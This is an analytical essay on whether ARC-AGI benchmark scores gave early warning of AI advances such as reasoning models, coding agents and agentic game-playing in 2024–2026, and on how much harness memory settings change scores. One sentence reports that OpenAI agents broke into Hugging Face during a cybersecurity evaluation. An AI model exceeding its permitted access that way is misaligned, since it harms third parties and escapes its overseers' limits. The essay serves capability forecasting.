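Greenblatt's forecast came closest. He wrote in June that scale would solve ARC-AGI, as it would many other benchmarks. He gave a 70% chance that three top engineers with $10 million and a year could get GPT-4o to outperform typical crowd workers for less than $100 per puzzle. OpenAI reached roughly that level in six months, but it used a different model, so the result does not strictly settle his forecast.

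The people who ran the benchmark read the same evidence more cautiously. In September, ARC Prize expected systems like o1 to keep struggling with problems that needed entirely new reasoning. Fifteen days before the o3 announcement, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) described ARC-AGI as unbeaten and as probably the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world. Knoop, one of the benchmark's founders, did see a change coming. Six months after launching the prize, he wrote on ARC Prize's site that o1 and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had moved beyond pure deep learning. In the same post he agreed with the California governor's veto of SB-1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, arguing that AGI still required innovation. He made this argument at about the time the new ideas were working.

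Observers disagreed about whether o3 itself was a new idea. Chollet guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning with a second model judging them. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes Interconnects, saw no evidence for this and thought the simplest explanation was that o3 scaled up o1's method. He noted that OpenAI employees had described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning. If Lambert is right, the important advance was already publicly available in September, and a score of 18% badly understated it.

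o1 did very well in mathematics and programming competitions but only modestly on ARC-AGI, and ARC Prize asked why in its own September post. Someone watching mathematics scores would therefore have seen the advance three months before o3 was announced. On the day of that announcement, the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath also rose from 2% to 25%. These results make it hard to accept the statement in *ARC-AGI-3* that ARC-AGI-1 was then the only benchmark to identify precisely the arrival of this kind of reasoning.

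### ARC-AGI-2 and the coding agents

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, and scores fell back to near zero. The released version of o3 got about 3%. Chollet and colleagues list o1-pro at 0.9%, below the 1.6% scored by the brute-force program that had won the 2020 competition, which suggests that such scores meant little. Still, one writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, cited the 3% as part of the evidence against AGI arriving very soon.

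The score was a poor guide to the following year.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium setting) | April 2025 | 3% | −3.5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 16% | −1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37.6% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 54.2% | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 77.1% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 85.0% | +1.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | +3.1 |

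The companies reported the scores from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 themselves, and There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, collected them. The startup Poetiq had also reached 54% by early December 2025. According to ARC Prize (2025), it used Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% by itself, with added software that had the model check and revise its answers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best private-set score in the 2026 competition, whose entries run offline, was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

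Measured in log-odds, the models improved at a nearly steady rate, gaining about 0.4 a month from April to November 2025 and about 0.45 a month from then until April 2026. The first figure depends on a score of three or four puzzles, but it would change little if o3 had solved one more or one fewer. On an ordinary chart, progress seems to speed up in the winter of 2025–26, when the best score more than doubled in five months. Progress was fast from the start, but it was hard to see in the early scores because the test's curve is S-shaped, so the same gain in log-odds adds fewer percentage points when scores are near zero.

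Coding agents spread over the same months. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs a programmer's files, in February 2025. In May, Anthropic made it generally available and OpenAI introduced its Codex agent. By November, according to Anthropic, Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), Knoop said capable coding agents arrived with the models of November and December 2025, and he linked their arrival to the saturation of ARC-AGI-2.

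The timing is looser than that. In those two months the leading scores were between about 38% and 54%, well short of saturation. An alarm set at 5%, the level at which Chollet and colleagues begin to see a consistent signal, would have gone off by July 2025, at least four months before Knoop's date. An alarm set at 85%, the threshold for the competition's grand prize, would have gone off in April 2026, about five months after it. Whether the scores lead or lag Knoop's date depends on the threshold, and nobody had tied a threshold to coding agents in advance.

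It is also uncertain how much of the rise reflects an ability to handle novelty. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) argues that reasoning models can now overfit even a test with hidden puzzles, if those puzzles are similar enough to the public ones. A company can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded, repeating this millions of times. ARC Prize cites its test of Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence that ARC data had been used in training. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colors ARC uses for those numbers. ARC Prize believes such exposure raised scores, but cannot say by how much or whether companies intended it.

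The link between ARC scores and coding may have another explanation. According to ARC Prize, reasoning models succeed where they have enough knowledge of the field and a computer can check the answers exactly. Grid puzzles, programming and much of mathematics meet both conditions. Scores in all three could have risen together because companies were training models on checkable problems, even if skill at unfamiliar puzzles is not a precursor of other abilities. In that case, a high ARC-AGI-2 score would be a reason to expect progress on other checkable tasks, but little evidence of progress on work that can't be graded automatically.

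### Predicted, or only registered?

ARC Prize says its benchmarks "predicted and tracked" the major breakthroughs, but the claim that they tracked them is much easier to defend than the claim that they predicted them. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose sharply when reasoning models arrived, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose while coding agents were becoming useful.

The best case for prediction is Chollet's 2019 hypothesis that existing methods would not be enough. The methods that finally succeeded did add extra computation on each problem. But Chollet forecast what would fail and gave no date, and ARC Prize did not recognize the extra computation as sufficient when o1 displayed it. Chollet also correctly forecast that ARC-AGI-2 would be hard for o3, and he was right by a wide margin, but that forecast was about the benchmark and not a breakthrough. ARC Prize's long review of 2025, published that December,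 does not mention coding agents. Its statements of March 2026 do make the connection, but the agents were already in wide use by then.

The four dates are only partly known.

| | Reasoning models (ARC-AGI-1) | Coding agents (ARC-AGI-2) |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Capability exists | Unknown, but before September 2024 | Unknown |
| (b) Laboratory sees it in a test | Unknown | Unknown |
| (c) Score is public | September 13, 2024 (o1-preview, 18%); December 20, 2024 (o3, 75.7%) | By July 2025 (above 5%); April 2026 (85%) |
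| (d) Effects outside the laboratory | For o3, not before February 2, 2025 (Deep Research) | November–December 2025, by Knoop's dating |

Without (a) and (b), we cannot work out how much notice the laboratories had. The public had 44 days between o3's score and the launch of Deep Research, the first product to use a version of o3. It had no notice of o1-preview, which ARC Prize tested after OpenAI had released it. For coding agents, the public's lead time ranges from more than four months to minus five months (a warning five months late), depending on the threshold.

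Even if both episodes count as successes, two is a small sample. An indicator that worked 22% of the time would be right twice in a row about one time in 20. The two tests also share a format and a designer, and ARC Prize chose which breakthroughs to match to them after those breakthroughs had happened. A fair count would include the advances from 2020 to 2024 that ARC-AGI-1 did not register.

A forecast is a better test. Knoop made one in March 2026, when the leading models were scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. According to TBPN Digest, he expected progress on its games to signal that agents could work effectively in unfamiliar, open-ended settings.

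## The record of ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

In under eight months, leading AI models went from almost total failure on ARC-AGI-3 to scores between 60% and just over 80%. ARC Prize tested most major releases as they came out, so we can work out what someone following the scores would have expected at each point in the year.

### The scores

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026, it reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI. The best single model scored 0.37%. The table shows leading models' scores on the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies on equal terms. This harness lets a model carry notes from one move to the next. Most of the dates come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, and Faisal reported the November scores.

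| Model | Date (2026) | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 25 | 0.37% | −5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% | −6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 1 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 62.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 81.2% | +1.5 |
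| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | 70.3% | +0.9 |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a different harness that preserves a model's private reasoning between moves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, still a very large rise in eight weeks.

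A model's settings can change its score even when the harness stays the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 38.6% on the standard harness at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. The maximum setting also cost less, $26,098 against $48,090, because the model finished games in fewer actions. Claude Opus 5 may have been able to score higher than 30.2%, since ARC Prize ran the games only at its High setting, one below its maximum. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes this to a short testing window.

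The ARC-AGI-3 series also lacks scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. ARC Prize lists Fable 5 on June 9 with only an ARC-AGI-2 score, 89.2%. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out the missing result on the day Astra came out and described Astra as OpenAI's competitor to Fable. If Fable 5 could have scored 20% or 30% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in June would have revealed the rise about six weeks before Opus 5 did.

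### What the scores near zero contained

Nobody could have told from leading models' ARC-AGI-3 scores in spring 2026 whether models were improving. The hidden set has 55 games, so completing only the first level of one six-level game, at the human baseline, adds about 0.09 percentage points to a system's overall score. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% equals about five such levels, and its lead over the best model at launch equals less than one. The April change in the scoring rule also moved scores by about half a percentage point, more than the entire score of any leading model that spring.

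The recordings of the games were more informative. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays and reasoning traces. The foundation used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand. It found three common kinds of failure.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out the rule behind it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one button rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint. It never combined these actions into a plan to reproduce the target picture by turning the container and then dipping it, and it scored zero.

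The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game with the key and the exit door, as Breakout and wasted its actions testing ideas from the wrong game. One would expect this mistake from a system with a lot of stored knowledge and little skill at setting it aside.

A model could finish a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the false premise that a click teleported its character. That level was easy enough to complete this way, but the second required pushing and matching shapes, and the model kept clicking on targets until the run ended. So some of the few points in the spring scores came from luck.

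*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 treated the games as objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had treated them as pictures, though the new model still committed to a wrong sub-goal. Readers could not have learned this from the score of 1.5%. A qualitative change of this kind could be an earlier signal than the score. However, a replay shows the combined behavior of a model and its harness, and OpenAI later traced much of its own model's confusion to the harness.

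Most people saw only the scores. The blogger ddxgz, who wrote *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models and humans*, had expected GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to score low, but not as low as they did. The title was accurate when the post appeared, but the size of the gap did not mean that closing it would take a long time. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score had risen from 3% to 54% in eight months.

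### Forecasting September from the curve

The table shows what a forecast made after each new record would have predicted for September 3. Each forecast extends a straight line, in log-odds, from the best score at launch through the new record.

| Forecast made | Latest record | Log-odds gained per month since launch | Forecast for September 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | 0.43% | 0.15 | Under 1% |
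| June 1 | 1.5% | 0.6 | 10% |
| July 9 | 7.8% | 0.9 | 31% |
| July 24 | 30.2% | 1.2 | 68% |

The actual score was 62.7%.

In April, the forecast was for almost no change. By July 9, scores had risen about 3.1 units in three and a half months, and the same pace for another eight weeks gave a forecast of 31%. Astra scored 62.7%, twice the forecast. At the July pace, scores would not have reached that level until mid-October, so Astra was about six weeks ahead of the trend.

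Measured from July 24, though, Astra was slightly below the trend. The July 9 line predicted about 12% for July 24, but Opus 5 scored 30.2%, a level the line did not reach until early September. If the series has a break, it came with Opus 5 in late July. Someone who looked at the chart only in early July and early September would have placed the break at Astra and credited the wrong company.

These forecasts depend heavily on which scores one uses. A line through only the June 1 and July 9 scores gives 51% for September 3, and a line through the two July scores gives 97%. With so few points, a forecaster could have defended any forecast from 31% to 97%, and one who picked 60% would have been partly lucky. For comparison, scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose by a nearly constant 0.4 to 0.45 units a month for a year.

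Log-odds also suit ARC-AGI-3 less well than they suit the grid puzzles. The logistic curve describes the chance of solving a problem, whereas ARC-AGI-3 scores are based on efficiency, squared and weighted toward later levels. A model that completes the same levels in half as many actions quadruples its score, which adds 1.4 log-odds units when scores are near zero. The rise from 1.5% to 7.8% could in principle have come entirely from models using fewer actions, so the acceleration in the table may partly reflect the scoring rule.

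How often people check the scores also matters. Someone who checked the best standard-harness score on the first day of each quarter would have found 0.37% in April, 1.5% in July and 62.7% in October. They would have missed both results from later in July, the only two that gave useful warning.

On July 29, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with settings OpenAI uses in its own products, up from 13.3% on the official harness. Outside programmers had already scored higher. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system by Sergey Rodionov that scored 99.0% on the public games on July 15 for $400. Its coding agent wrote a model of each game as a Python program, checked it, and used it to plan. Ryan Brown's system, which reached 99.9% on July 19, required any guess about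 the rules to account for everything seen so far before the agent could make another move.

Existing models were getting high scores with the help of added software, as they had in Ryan Greenblatt's work on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. Scores on public games are weaker evidence, but by the start of August it was reasonable to expect an official score above 50% within a few months.

An alarm set at a score of 5% would have gone off on July 9, 56 days before Astra's result. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. An alarm set at 48% would have gone off on September 3, the day of Astra's result. An alarm set at 100%, the advertised human level, would not have gone off on the standard harness by early December.

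The later alarm would have given the public almost no lead time, compared with 44 days for o3. OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited number of organizations at about the time ARC Prize published Astra's score, and promised that paying ChatGPT subscribers would get access within days. Anyone who wanted weeks to prepare had to act on earlier models' scores.

### Research mathematics at 7.8%

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% in July was a record, but it was strangely low for a model that could do research mathematics. According to OpenAI, Sol had solved long-standing open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture concerns networks of points joined by lines, in which removing any single line never cuts off one part from another. It is that every such network has a set of closed loops that together pass along each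 line exactly twice.

Two days after Sol's release, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed it as solving 34 of the 41 private problems (82.93%) in the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Another model had already scored higher. Sol had also finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, and it beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after Sol's training data ended.

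The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter post about the ARC result, called the 7.8% score scandalous, but then explained that it was not, because the games look easy to people but are meant to require a kind of intelligence that AI lacks. On this reading, Sol was excellent at mathematics but poor at learning, and the benchmark correctly distinguished the two abilities. Chollet's definition of intelligence allows a system to have one without the other.

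OpenAI instead attributed Sol's low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its experiment supports much of this explanation, though not all of it. Sol could settle a famous conjecture, yet even with OpenAI's preferred settings it scored 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

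Which explanation is right matters little to someone using ARC-AGI-3 as an alarm. AI could solve open research problems by the end of July at the latest, when scores on the games had only just begun to rise from near zero. Anyone who waited for a score of 50% before taking AI's effect on mathematics seriously would have been more than a month late. An alarm set at 50% would also have given no warning before OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July.

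Sol had research ability before it had skill at unfamiliar games, so the rest of the year does not show that skill at such games has to come first.

### How robust is the skill?

Astra's score might also have been a false alarm, reflecting a narrow skill at this kind of game rather than a general ability to learn.

ARC Prize's analysis of how Astra played suggests that the model had overcome the most common weakness ARC Prize identified in the spring, when models noticed what actions did but failed to build a picture of the whole game. Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. In the game s5i5, for instance, it recorded the current level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of the moving parts in a few symbols, and matched each operation to the control that performed it.

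ARC Prize also reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the run that scored 99.9%, because a system that beat the median that often would score far above the 62.7% Astra scored on the standard harness.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims made for language models, responded within hours in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he took Astra's notes as vindication. He accepted that the model was probably a real advance, but wrote that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, which he called "THE key question." He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that OpenAI had not explained how the system worked and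 had given early access to enthusiasts but not to skeptics. He described his view as very tentative.

Marcus therefore expects Astra to struggle in the same open-ended settings that Mike Knoop's March forecast was about, and people can check which of them is right. Marcus proposed testing Astra on ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. According to The Next Web, Knoop was cautious too and wrote that the evidence for calling Astra AGI was lacking.

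Gains on ARC-AGI-3 may reflect a narrow skill. The technology news site The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's sudden gain in July, that targeted training was a plausible cause, and that independent tests suggested smaller improvements elsewhere. Specialized systems can also do well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using open-source software that runs offline. That is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard harness, although the two ran under different conditions. This does not mean that the winning entry was as capable as Astra in general. On ARC-AGI-2, a model of only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, about the same as the far larger Claude Opus 4.5 a year earlier.

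On the other hand, the score is hard to raise without a strong model. Every company has had the same 25 public games to practice on since March, and most of their models still do badly. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6% on the same two tests in November. The models that did well came from three companies, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8% on the standard harness. All three companies could have trained on imitations of the games, but a leak or a single company's trick would not explain the pattern.

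Scores also rose alongside other AI achievements. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team pointed to OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and to Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The team argued that this work, like the games, drew on the abilities to find a goal, plan, remember and explore. That makes it less likely that Astra's score was a false alarm. But ARC Prize made this connection only afterwards, as it had with reasoning models and coding agents, and AI had been solving open problems in mathematics since at least July. Marcus also expected Astra to do well at work that can be checked, such as proofs, so these results don't settle his question.

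Another measure of lead time is how long slower companies took to catch up. xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 10% on September 21, 74 days after Sol reached 7.8%. DeepSeek's best listed result was still below Sol's after 100 days. If a dangerous ability spread at the same pace, defenders would have two to three months or more after the first company's score before other developers had the ability, but they would have no advance warning of what the first company's own model might do.

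### FrontierMath and the life of a test

FrontierMath's Tier 4 is a useful comparison because it measures almost the opposite of what ARC-AGI-3 does. Its problems are new and mostly unpublished, but solving them takes a great deal of advanced mathematical knowledge. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems in a revised version, or 97.6%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98% and calls the test saturated.

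The tier's score rose by about 0.4 log-odds units a month in the year to July 2026, close to the rate on ARC-AGI-2. At that rate, the September score would be 91%, or 37 problems. Astra solved 40, three more than projected. Progress may have sped up, but only seven problems were left, so even a huge advance could have added no more than seven to the score. A jump can be as hard to detect when scores are near the maximum as when they are near zero.

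For most of the year, though, FrontierMath gave more useful warning of gains in mathematical ability. Its scores were visibly rising through the middle of the range while scores on ARC-AGI-3 were below 2%. Even so, single figures from launch announcements need care. According to The Next Web, a Fortune reporter compared saved copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found that five figures had changed. One was Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, which fell from 87.8% to 78%. Anyone using that page to estimate OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would have got a different answer depending on when they read it.

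If we count a test as informative while the best language model scores between 5% and 95%, the informative periods are as follows.

| Test | Released | Best score reaches 5% | Best score reaches 95% | Informative for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | May 2024 | By June 2026 | At most 25 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | By July 2025 | September 2026 | About 14 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | July 2025 | September 2026 | About 14 months |
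| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | July 2026 | Not by early December | 5 months so far |
| ARC-AGI-3, best available harness | March 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 | Under 2 months |

The limits of 5% and 95% are arbitrary, but other limits would give a similar ordering. ARC-AGI-1 took almost five years to become informative about language models, and ARC-AGI-3 took three and a half months. On the harness that got the best performance from the models, ARC-AGI-3 then stayed informative for only 56 days, so a safety team that reviewed the evidence every three months could have missed the entire period.

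When a test saturates, its designers have to build a harder one, which takes time. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which will require a system to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones, and hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score came in September 2026, which leaves at least four months in which the best models do well on every ARC test and the next jump could raise their scores by only a few points.

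## Experiments on how much a score depends on the test setup

A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together. In 2026, several teams changed the harness while keeping the model fixed, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 25 to 82 percentage points.

### Two memory settings

OpenAI's July 2026 experiment is the easiest to interpret because the model and the games stayed the same. Two OpenAI employees looked through GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts because its low score puzzled them. OpenAI traced much of the model's difficulty to two features of the standard harness.

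The standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning, the long working-out it writes before each move, as soon as the model had moved. Suppose that at move 12 a model works out that a key must match a door and plans to change the key. At move 13, its input includes its past moves and some brief notes, but not the earlier reasoning or the plan. Unless it put the idea in a note, it has to work it out again.

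The other was the length of the record. The harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 pictures at most, and many levels take more moves than that. Late in a long level, the record no longer included the moves from which the model had learned the controls.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction replaces a conversation that gets too long with a summary. With both settings on, Sol spent less time reasoning before each move and stuck to coherent strategies. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

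On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published only the combined effect on the score, so we don't know how much each setting contributed.

The starting point of 13.3% differs from Sol's official 7.8% because the games were different. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The two settings produced a threefold gain, from 13.3% to OpenAI's 38.3%. Comparing 38.3% with the official 7.8% would overstate that gain as fivefold.

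The settings raised the score by 1.4 log-odds units. Official scores rose by about 1.15 units a month between March and September, so the settings added as much as about five weeks of progress. On ARC-AGI-2, where progress was slower, a gain of that size took about three months.

OpenAI's finding also casts doubt on how people interpreted the low scores in the spring. ARC Prize had described the scores below 1% as failures of reasoning, such as knowing what an action does but not how the game works. In June, ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 490 actions on the fourth level of the game dc22, trying five contradictory theories and repeating identical clicks. A model that reasons well might also play like this if it kept forgetting its earlier theories. Under the limit OpenAI described, Opus 4.8 could have seen fewer than a tenth of those actions at once.

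### ARC Prize's two harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the new one the Provider Adapter. Where the standard harness keeps only a model's notes, the adapter preserves its reasoning and compacts long conversations, as OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize published the scores and costs at each level of reasoning effort, including these:

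| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, which was true on only one of the harnesses.

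Memory saved money as well as raising the score. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) compares the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved with both the adapter and the standard harness. On these, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) and were about 3.7 times as fast. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best result with the standard harness.

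Raising effort from medium to maximum added 24 points on the standard harness and almost nothing on the adapter. Scores on the adapter had little room to rise, but thinking hard before every move may also make up for lost memory. A tester with only the standard harness would have concluded that Astra needed long reasoning to play well.

Other models show similar gaps. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. OpenAI's model leads Google's by about 20 points on the standard harness but only 2.5 with the adapter. Eleven weeks of development between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra added about 8 points on the standard harness, while changing the harness added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's best score.

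### Whether a harness should be neutral

ARC Prize made its standard harness generic so that models' shortcomings would be visible and companies would compete on equal terms. The best evidence for this policy is a test with Duke University, described by The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game that the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score evidently owed much to the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. Chollet argues that a truly general AI should not need human guidance for a particular task, since ordinary people manage the same games without help.

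This is a good argument against harnesses that contain knowledge of a game, but a weak one against the adapter, which restores a model's memory without giving it hints about the games. The people who set the human baseline could remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so the comparison is fairer if the model can too.

OpenAI argues that models should be tested as people use them. It trains and sells its models with retained reasoning, so a score without it reflects a product that hardly anyone uses. The company has also found other public benchmarks where a generic harness dropped the reasoning and produced surprisingly low scores.

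A generic harness probably puts models that rely on retained reasoning at a disadvantage to models that take good notes. Better note-taking could explain some of Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness, where Fable scored 81.2% and Astra scored 70.3%.

But if each company chooses its own settings, a higher score may come from a better model or from better settings. The tester also can't read the reasoning that passes through the adapter. ARC Prize decided to publish both scores from September, clearly labeled. For someone using the benchmark as a warning, the adapter score is the better estimate of what a model can do, because anyone with a serious purpose, good or bad, will choose the setup that works. The standard score is better for judging whether models have changed since the last release.

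Scores on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, depend less on the harness. In *Does the Harness Matter?*, Huang and Sun found that changing the harness while keeping the same model moved scores by only 5 or 6 points, while changing the model within the same harness moved them by up to 18. A stripped-down harness they built did about as well as the original at 41% lower cost. The harness probably mattered less here because they compared complete agent harnesses, whereas the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness lacks something that a long game requires.

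### From 30% to 99.95%

In August 2026, the makers of Strands, an open-source toolkit for building agents, announced that it had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 99.95%. In the setup described in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the software writes the current board to one text file and adds it to a second file that holds the game's full history. Opus 5 can search this history, write small programs to analyze it, and check its ideas against what happened. It then writes a list of moves to a third file, the software carries them out, and the cycle repeats. Over 25 games, Opus 5 wrote 734 programs for its own use.

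The announcement does not name the problem set, but 25 is the number of public games. Four Signals' *How a Strands agent took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 99.95%* (2026), a summary of a post by the Amazon Web Services engineer Morgan Willis, confirms that the agent played the public set. The agent completed all 183 levels in a single eight-hour run for $830. Its instructions contained no information about the games, and the buttons had generic labels.

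The 30% is Opus 5's official score, from the semi-private games. NVIDIA's agent AVO, which the company had first used to speed up code for graphics chips, scored 100% with Opus 5 on the public games. The comparison therefore changes the games as well as the harness, so the harness cannot account for all of the 70-point difference. NVIDIA itself warned that the gap did not measure what AVO contributed, because ARC Prize had used a different reasoning setting and a very different setup.

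GPT-5.6 Sol allows a better comparison because it has been run on the public games in three harnesses. The third, Schema, from Zeng and colleagues, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the game, and use the program to plan.

| Harness | Games | Sol's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Public | 38.3% |
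| Schema | Public | 95.35% |

Schema's figure is somewhat inflated. When Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues ran it again at maximum effort and kept the higher score. They could also refine their harness on the same games they reported results on. But these effects would have to be very large to account for most of a rise from 13% to 95%.

It is less clear how well such systems would do on hidden games. According to ARC Prize, Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, a prizewinner in its 2026 competition, found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, which are unpublished, with only general-purpose memory, but it is a stronger model than Opus 5.

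### High scores from specialized systems

The opposite problem is a high score from a system with little general ability. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced the results of its annual competition, in which programs run offline on private problems. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but nobody claimed its $700,000 grand prize.

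The programs ran offline, so leaked problems are unlikely to explain their scores. They solved puzzles and games that were new to them. But their designers knew the format, had months to prepare, and submitted 98,208 entries between them. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, that preparation counts against the programs, though the leaderboard records only their scores.

Competition entries vary in how specialized they are. The system with which Tufa Labs led at the end of June was fairly generic, although ARC Prize describes entries in general as "purpose-built." According to ARC Prize, it combined Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, with a live Python session in which the model could write and run code. The team found that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse, and credited its progress to better base models and to letting the model see pictures. The runner-up,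 Reki, included some hand-written rules that made exploratory clicks favor small, button-like shapes and stopped the program from clicking on kinds of objects that never responded.

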